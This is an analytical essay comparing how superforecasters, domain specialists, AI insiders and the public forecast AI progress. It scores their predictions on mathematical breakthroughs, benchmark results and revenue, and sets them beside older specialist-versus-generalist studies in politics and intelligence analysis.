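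The 14 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a 39% chance that this would happen before 2030, even though the question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Metaculus users could also be cautious about the short term. The 75 who answered *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance that this would happen before July 2025, and it did not.

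### The proofs of 2026

Early in 2026, progress on open problems still looked slow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Open Problems* is a list of unsolved problems chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed solution. Metaculus asked how many of these Epoch's index would show as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave 29% to exactly two and 8% to more than two, leaving about 63% for one or fewer, which was correct. If anything, the crowd was slightly too optimistic about AI.

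The software developer Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress toward the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000 but did not disclose how many attempts had failed, so nobody could calculate a success rate, which is what a forecaster most needs. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that month that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The commenter also cited Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried the Millennium problems and failed. By then, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch's list.

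That failure was a poor guide to later progress. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on 6 October it published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried, or 9%. OpenAI says 63% of the 372 were complete solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems tried. Each took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000.

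One of the October results was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which showed that the nontrivial zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the full hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the steps. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

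djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, took the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had produced more than four.

With a half-life of 100 years, the expected number of solutions in six months for a list of 100 problems is about 0.35. Under that model, even four solutions would be roughly a one-in-2,000 event, so 32 is effectively impossible. If the rate of those six months continued, the half-life of these problems would be about 11 months. Wikipedia's list differs from djbinder's, and both differ from the AI-ranked list of 500 top problems, of which OpenAI's October release solved 90. But no plausible difference between the lists could explain a ninety-fold gap.

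The survival model had described the past fairly well. Its half-life implies 0.7 solutions a year from the 100 problems, and the actual rate was less than one a year, with fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years. It failed in 2026 because the rate changed. Hisano and Sornette had warned of this danger, but they were worried about growth in the number of mathematicians, which is gradual. In 2026, AI models could attempt thousands of problems at once at low cost, so the number of attempts per year jumped. The solutions also shared a cause, so a forecast that treated each conjecture separately was much too confident about the total.

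### Forecasts just before the Riemann proof

Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus's central estimate for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the estimate had been in the 2040s in July. He adds that the comparison is slightly unfair, because many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Active forecasters probably expected a resolution somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

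These estimates were wrong, but much less wrong than the survival models. If the chance is the same every year, a median nine years away implies about 7% a year, ten times the rate from a 100-year half-life. The crowd had noticed that something had changed and moved its forecast date about a decade closer between July and November. Its members may also have been updating too slowly in response to news.

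Mathematicians did no better. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 a month before the proof. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt said the hardest problems AI could solve were about as difficult as a contest question that a strong student could answer in a couple of hours. He expected AI to resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and spent at least a few hours on. This forecast was correct but far too modest. He also thought that models might do high-quality mathematical research once they could handle software tasks that take a person six months, which gave forecasters an indicator to watch.

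The October results surprised many mathematicians as well. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". In September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Auffinger had warned in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody could predict where mathematics would be in two years, or even in three months.

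An AI forecaster fared worst of all. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A half-life of 100 years gives 0.08% for 40 days, so Claude did no better than the historical base rate, despite six weeks of evidence that the base rate no longer applied. The answer's log score of −7.6 would outweigh a long run of good forecasts. Claude later said its biggest mistake was ignoring the fact that someone had asked. People rarely ask about such a short window unless something has already happened.

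### How the LEAP question will resolve

Mathematicians have accepted that AI helped to solve two Millennium problems in 2026, but this does not settle the LEAP question. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must then agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have been made without AI.

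Under these rules the 2027 question will resolve "no", because a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The median expert's 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% a score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the 2026 proofs but gave 60% without reading the rules will score 0.36, so scores on this question will reflect knowledge of the rules more than understanding of AI.

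The 2030 question is still open. For a "yes", a qualifying outlet must publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and the institute must then act promptly. If the institute takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the answer will be "no" again. Computer checking removes most doubt about whether the Riemann proof is correct, but Alpöge did not write a conventional paper, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the code. The condition on the AI's role should be easy to meet, since Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

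Other sites would judge the same proof differently. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* stood at 29% for a solution before 2027. The Riemann hypothesis is on its list, but the market's creator requires AI to have done more than 90% of the work. Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to it, so even someone who knew in April that a proof was coming could not have been sure of winning a bet on this market.

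### Who saw it coming

No group in these records predicted the 2026 wave. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave nearly the same forecasts, so combining the superforecasters' median with the experts' would have changed almost nothing. The people who came closest were scattered across the groups and included the quarter of experts who gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, Mayland, and the Metaculus users who gave a 58% chance of a solution before 2028.

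According to LEAP's summary of the panel's reasons, high forecasters mostly pointed to the rapid rise in AI's scores on mathematical tests, including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to Hassabis's statement. Low forecasters pointed to how rarely these problems had been solved, or thought that solving one would need a new kind of AI. The outcome better matched the high forecasters' reasons. Hassabis's deadline implied a solution by mid-2026, and the Navier–Stokes solution came in September, although OpenAI released it, not Google DeepMind.

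The forecasters who gave high probabilities and relied on Hassabis were repeating an insider's view, but they needed some judgement to choose to believe him, because the Clay Institute's president had said nearly the opposite. Specialists in mathematics knew how hard the problems were, but in 2026 the timing depended more on how fast the AI systems attempting them were improving, which specialists in AI knew. A generalist could have forecast better by working out which kind of specialist to rely on.

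Some of the successes were probably luck. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027, and reminded readers of the bet on the day of the proof. Many people make bold predictions online, and those who turn out to be right are the ones who bring them up again. Aaronson had a more modest success the night before the announcement, when a dinner guest asked whether a proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, given the quasi-Riemann result.

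### The swing on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, attention turned to P versus NP. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that traders betting real money had raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The odds went from 1 to 19 to better than 1 to 1, which means the traders treated the week's news as at least 19 times as likely if the problem is resolved by then as if it isn't.

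Laplace's rule gives about 2% for the 13 months to the end of 2027, so even the old price was above the base rate. Mowshowitz thought the old price should have been higher still, but called the jump an overreaction. He was most sceptical of the 16% that traders gave to a resolution before the end of 2026, then 37 days away, and thought the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

McKenzie did not trade, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than the typical buyer's. An AI company may already have a proof that it has not announced, as Anthropic did for several days in November. A price jump could therefore reflect a leak, a sensible inference from the Riemann proof, or traders copying one another, and an outside observer can't tell which.

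## Tournaments on AI progress

Questions about AI progress test generalists more fairly than mathematical conjectures do. New scores come out many times a year, and the answer is usually a number that anyone can look up. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to specialists and superforecasters, so their forecasts can be compared directly.

### A miss in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, hired professional generalist forecasters to predict how AI models would score on several tests over the following years. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, but the best model scored 50%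 by the end of June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just as that result came out. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or catastrophic risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Everyone estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost, and could choose to answer more.

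The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which revised the forecasts again. Finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could change its own. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations, and on questions about the distant future it also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

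This gave generalists an unusually good chance to learn from specialists, because they could read the specialists' reasons and question them for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2%. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody could check the distant forecasts for decades.

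### How the short-run forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists who answered questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

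Specialists and superforecasters were not equally accurate on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long texts. The last column is the specialists' log score minus the superforecasters', using natural logarithms and treating each group's figure as a single forecast.

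| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.83 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.24 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.77 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.04 |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Their log scores on the question are therefore ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45. The gap of 1.32 is the natural logarithm of 3.7, the ratio between the two probabilities. The Brier scores are closer, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists.

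The log score also helps to explain how superforecasters could do badly on AI and still match the specialists overall. Suppose the superforecasters again gave 2.3%, and the specialists 8.6%, to each of a series of unlikely events. Each time an event failed to happen, the superforecasters would gain 0.067 on the specialists. About 20 such gains would make up for their loss on one gold medal, and the lower forecast would score better if such events happened less than about 5% of the time. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a habit of giving low probabilities helped on most of them.

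The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. The same advance in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated it would have missed on every question. Both groups did underestimate it, and even the specialists gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6%.

Forecasts of climate technology showed the opposite pattern. Both groups were far too optimistic, but superforecasters were less so than specialists. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines that take carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

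A funder who averaged the two groups' forecasts would have had a better forecast on climate technology and a worse one on AI. On the four AI questions, the average of the two probabilities scores 0.39 worse per question than the specialists' forecast alone. The generalists expected less change than the specialists did. Whether that improved the forecast depended on the subject, and nobody could have known in 2022 on which subjects it would help.

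### Simple rules and the median

Individual participants, superforecasters included, failed to beat either "no change" or trend extrapolation, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. This is disappointing for a tournament that took 169 people several months, though the result covers all 38 questions, and a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on the ones about AI.

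The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues had found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, so the near-term questions did little to distinguish them from the less worried. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

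### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over a shorter period. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. RE-Bench measures research engineering on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and human specialists score 1. SWE-Bench Verified tests real software repairs, Cybench tests hacking-contest tasks, and OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

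| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

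The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the median forecast came closer than "no change" on all five tests. The RE-Bench result slightly overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because the actual score comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's notes, but using the median kept such mistakes from distorting the result.

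Forecasters were further off on Cybench than on any other test. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. The second argument was wrong, though it resembles the political reasoning that good generalists use.

Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. The survey's starting figure was out of date because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, so even starting from the true figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Some may have confused revenue over the year with the annualised rate at its end, but of 33 written explanations, only two clearly did, while nine clearly used the right measure.

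The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects than on test scores partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Forecasting an immature field is more like the survey's real-world questions than its questions about test scores.

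### Whether the respondents were generalists

Few of the 421 participants fit the usual description of a generalist. They were mostly junior insiders, with some enthusiasts and a few skilled forecasters. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Ajeya Cotra, who specialises in forecasting AI, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster, came 14th.

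Their success therefore shows that people who follow a field closely can forecast its test scores a year ahead, but it does not show that outsiders can. They were also self-selected. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to subscribe to such a newsletter, and they will look skilled in a year of rapid progress. Epoch AI's comparison gives some reason to doubt that this explains all of their success. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly better forecasts for the year than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

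The forecasting horizon also matters. The 2022 tournament covered events two or three years away, while the AI Digest survey covered a single year and came after o3 had already produced a jump in scores. On FrontierMath, a respondent who knew of o3's 24% had to foresee a rise of 17 points, compared with 39 points for one who started from the earlier record of 2%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

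LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, has repeated the comparison more often since mid-2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can measure how their views change.

The panel initially underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years early. A reader pointed out that the test set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, only two more than other models had already collectively solved. A model can beat a forecast by luck on such a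 small test, but the question will still resolve at 33% or above.

Superforecasters disagreed strongly among themselves on this question, with a quarter of them expecting at least 60% by 2030. The institute also noted that experts and superforecasters usually gave similar forecasts, and that when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

That gap had nearly closed by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists answered on the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Two other questions used the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the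 length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a given success rate, here 80%.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

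The impact figures are averages and the others are medians. Superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did, which halved the difference between them. They also expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. The median superforecaster expected most of the panel to agree in 2047 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert in 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and specialists in 2046. This reversal is only suggestive because the definitions and the people differ, but the other comparisons here also suggest that superforecasters have moved toward expecting faster AI progress.

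The update was still too small. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours, so a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Three groups with very different backgrounds had given nearly the same forecast, and AI had almost reached it with more than seven months to go. A funder would have learned little from consulting a second group, because all three made the same error.

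### Faster AI research and help with virology

Two smaller studies asked about consequences of AI progress. In one, a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a 20% chance to a large acceleration of AI research, and superforecasters gave 8%. The specialists' probability was 2.5 times the superforecasters', the same ratio as between the two groups' average probabilities on the four AI questions from 2022. This suggests that superforecasters were still discounting AI progress by a similar factor, though it does not show that the specialists are right again.

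In the other study, in 2025, the institute asked biology specialists and superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. Most specialists expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with such work. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake about biological weapons.

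Knowing virology did not help much on this question, because the hard part was judging the models. Virologists know how hard the test is for people, but language models often do well on tasks that people find hard. The question spanned two fields, so the specialists also needed experience with recent models, and without it they were partly generalists.

### Todd's scoring of eighteen months of forecasts

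In the most recent scoring, which compares more kinds of forecaster, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who joined LEAP in August 2025, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had taken the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them would have done well.

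Todd's LEAP forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, asked months before LEAP existed, gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, which matched the best score. They were a self-selected group that followed AI, and they forecast more progress, and sooner, than LEAP's carefully chosen panel of experts and superforecasters did later with more information.

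Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also underestimated the effect of steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a test score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly.

Trend extrapolation beat the individuals in the 2022 tournament, but its forecasts can depend heavily on the chosen starting point, as FrontierMath shows. The score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and a trend forecast for the end of 2026 extends the past year's change in log-odds by another year. That forecast is 96% if the starting score is the 2% from before o3, and 60% if it is o3's own 24%. Both starting scores date from the last weeks of 2024.

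Todd's conclusion needs some discounting because he scored the forecasts before their deadline. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 is already known to be too low if AI has passed it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline and would probably be scored as on track. Scoring early therefore finds more underestimates than overestimates. Superforecasters clearly underestimated revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, expecting $90 billion annualised by the end of 2026, when the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high, as he acknowledges.

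The bias cannot explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, or the December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted that a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved in about 2054. Forecasts of broad social effects held up better. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none.

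### Why superforecasters expected too little

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than specialists on all four AI questions in 2022, and both groups' probabilities were too low. Question wording can explain at most the error they shared, not the difference between them, because both groups read the same questions. Wording can greatly change estimates of tiny probabilities. In comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers discuss a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Wording has much less room to affect forecasts of test scores.

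Reliance on base rates fits the evidence better. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists in AI and in climate technology, as a habit of starting from the past would produce. But starting from the past should include extending its trends, which they did not fully do for AI spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Spending would take more than six years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half at 34%. The specialists' range of 6% to 20% was only slightly closer to Epoch AI's. Some participants argued that training costs had been flat for several years and that companies were cutting back.

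Karger's summary of the arguments points to the same cause. People who worried less about AI were more confident that the gains from larger models would slow down, or that regulation or a shortage of data would stop them. These were all reasons for a trend to end, and they were reasonable to expect in 2022. But forecasters who list the ways a trend could end, without checking how often similar trends have ended within three years, will expect too little progress.

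Participants' accounts give some support to the idea that superforecasters spent too little time on AI. One participant needed about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast on pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details, and most of the notes seemed hastily written. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. A biology specialist, whom the tournament counted as an expert, wrote that on AI questions they had gone with what everyone else was predicting.

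More time did not bring agreement about long-run risk, however. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and according to Karger they came to understand each other's arguments. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds, but the best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both sides thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the worried at 88%.

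That study concerned the end of the century, so it doesn't show whether more attention would improve forecasts of next year's scores. The LEAP results suggest it might. Superforecasters who had answered AI questions repeatedly for nine months revised their forecasts more than the experts did and ended up roughly in agreement with them. But they had also seen AI pass one forecast after another, which alone could have changed their minds.

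The difference between the groups also depends on who took part. A commenter on the announcement of the 2022 results noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed were probably more inclined than their colleagues to expect rapid progress. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the specialists may have done better on the AI questions more because they took AI seriously than because they had technical knowledge.

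McCluskey's account most directly supports the explanation that superforecasters distrusted insiders. He recalled that many of them suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments with AI, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. People who had seen AI oversold for decades had good reason to discount its researchers' claims. Todd's scoring suggests that the discount should have been small, since even company leaders, who have the strongest motive to exaggerate, were only a little too optimistic.

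Distrust served the same superforecasters well on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the specialists were the more hopeful group and did worse.

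## Specialists and generalists compared in other fields

Researchers compared specialists with outsiders in politics and medicine long before they did so in AI. In a fair comparison, both groups answer the same questions at the same time, and the researchers combine each group's answers in the same way. In the best-known comparison, between amateur forecasters and intelligence analysts, the researchers combined the two groups' answers in different ways.

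### *Expert Political Judgment*

Much of the scepticism about specialists comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book in which Philip Tetlock scored political specialists' forecasts of events one to five years ahead. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, the specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The paper also corrects the popular summary that they did little better than chance, since the book did not show that "dart-tossing chimps" would have done as well.

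The "dilettantes" who matched the specialists in Tetlock's book were not generalist forecasters. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) reviewed every study they could find comparing forecasters with experts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Leech later went back to Tetlock's book and found that the dilettantes also had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own fields. Undergraduates did far worse. Tetlock could not test amateurs with a record of accurate forecasting because nobody had yet identified any.

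In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Everyone answered the same questions at the same time, and the Brier scores below are averages of individual scores, so the comparison is fair in these respects.

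| Topic | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 forecasts | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 forecasts | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting border changes. Their advantage on nuclear weapons came mainly from telling risky countries from safe ones. They also exaggerated the danger less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to overstate risks that make their own field look important.

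The evidence is limited. Only 15 of the nuclear forecasters counted as specialists, and the five changes involve three countries (India, counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea, each counted in both years). Participants guessed quickly, in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialist knowledge to help only to the extent that specialists get feedback on their accuracy and can see what causes events. Specialists on nuclear weapons know lasting facts about centrifuges and enriched uranium that limit what a government can do. Specialists on secession may have no facts as dependable, which could explain why they had no advantage.

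### Amateurs against analysts with secret information

On 1 November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters in a government project had performed about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People have cited this ever since as proof that superforecasters beat professionals who have classified information.

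The study usually cited for the claim is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein managed the tournament at IARPA. The paper compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the US government's classified network. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on that market, trading with points instead of money, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

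Goldstein's team used 139 questions that ran on both platforms between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. The two platforms combined forecasts differently. The analysts' forecast was a market price, while the project's came from a poll that gave more weight to people with better past accuracy, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, and was then extremized.

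The poll also mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells its superforecasters' forecasts. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published, so the figure probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the previous year's results.

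Most of the gap disappeared when Leech and Yagudin compared like with like. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up article for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. An early description of the result, quoted by AI Impacts, also suggests that the two markets were about equally accurate. In that description, the project beat the analysts by 25% or 30%, which is about the margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market.

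Leech and Yagudin attribute part of the 34.7% gap to the better way of combining forecasts. They suspect that polling analysts and combining their forecasts the same way would have narrowed the gap, but nobody ran such a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a set of large experiments on forecasting methods, suggests that who takes part matters more than the choice between a market and a poll, because crowds of proven forecasters beat other crowds by more than the two methods differed. The project had identified its best people and gave them more weight, and the intelligence agencies could have done the same with their analysts.

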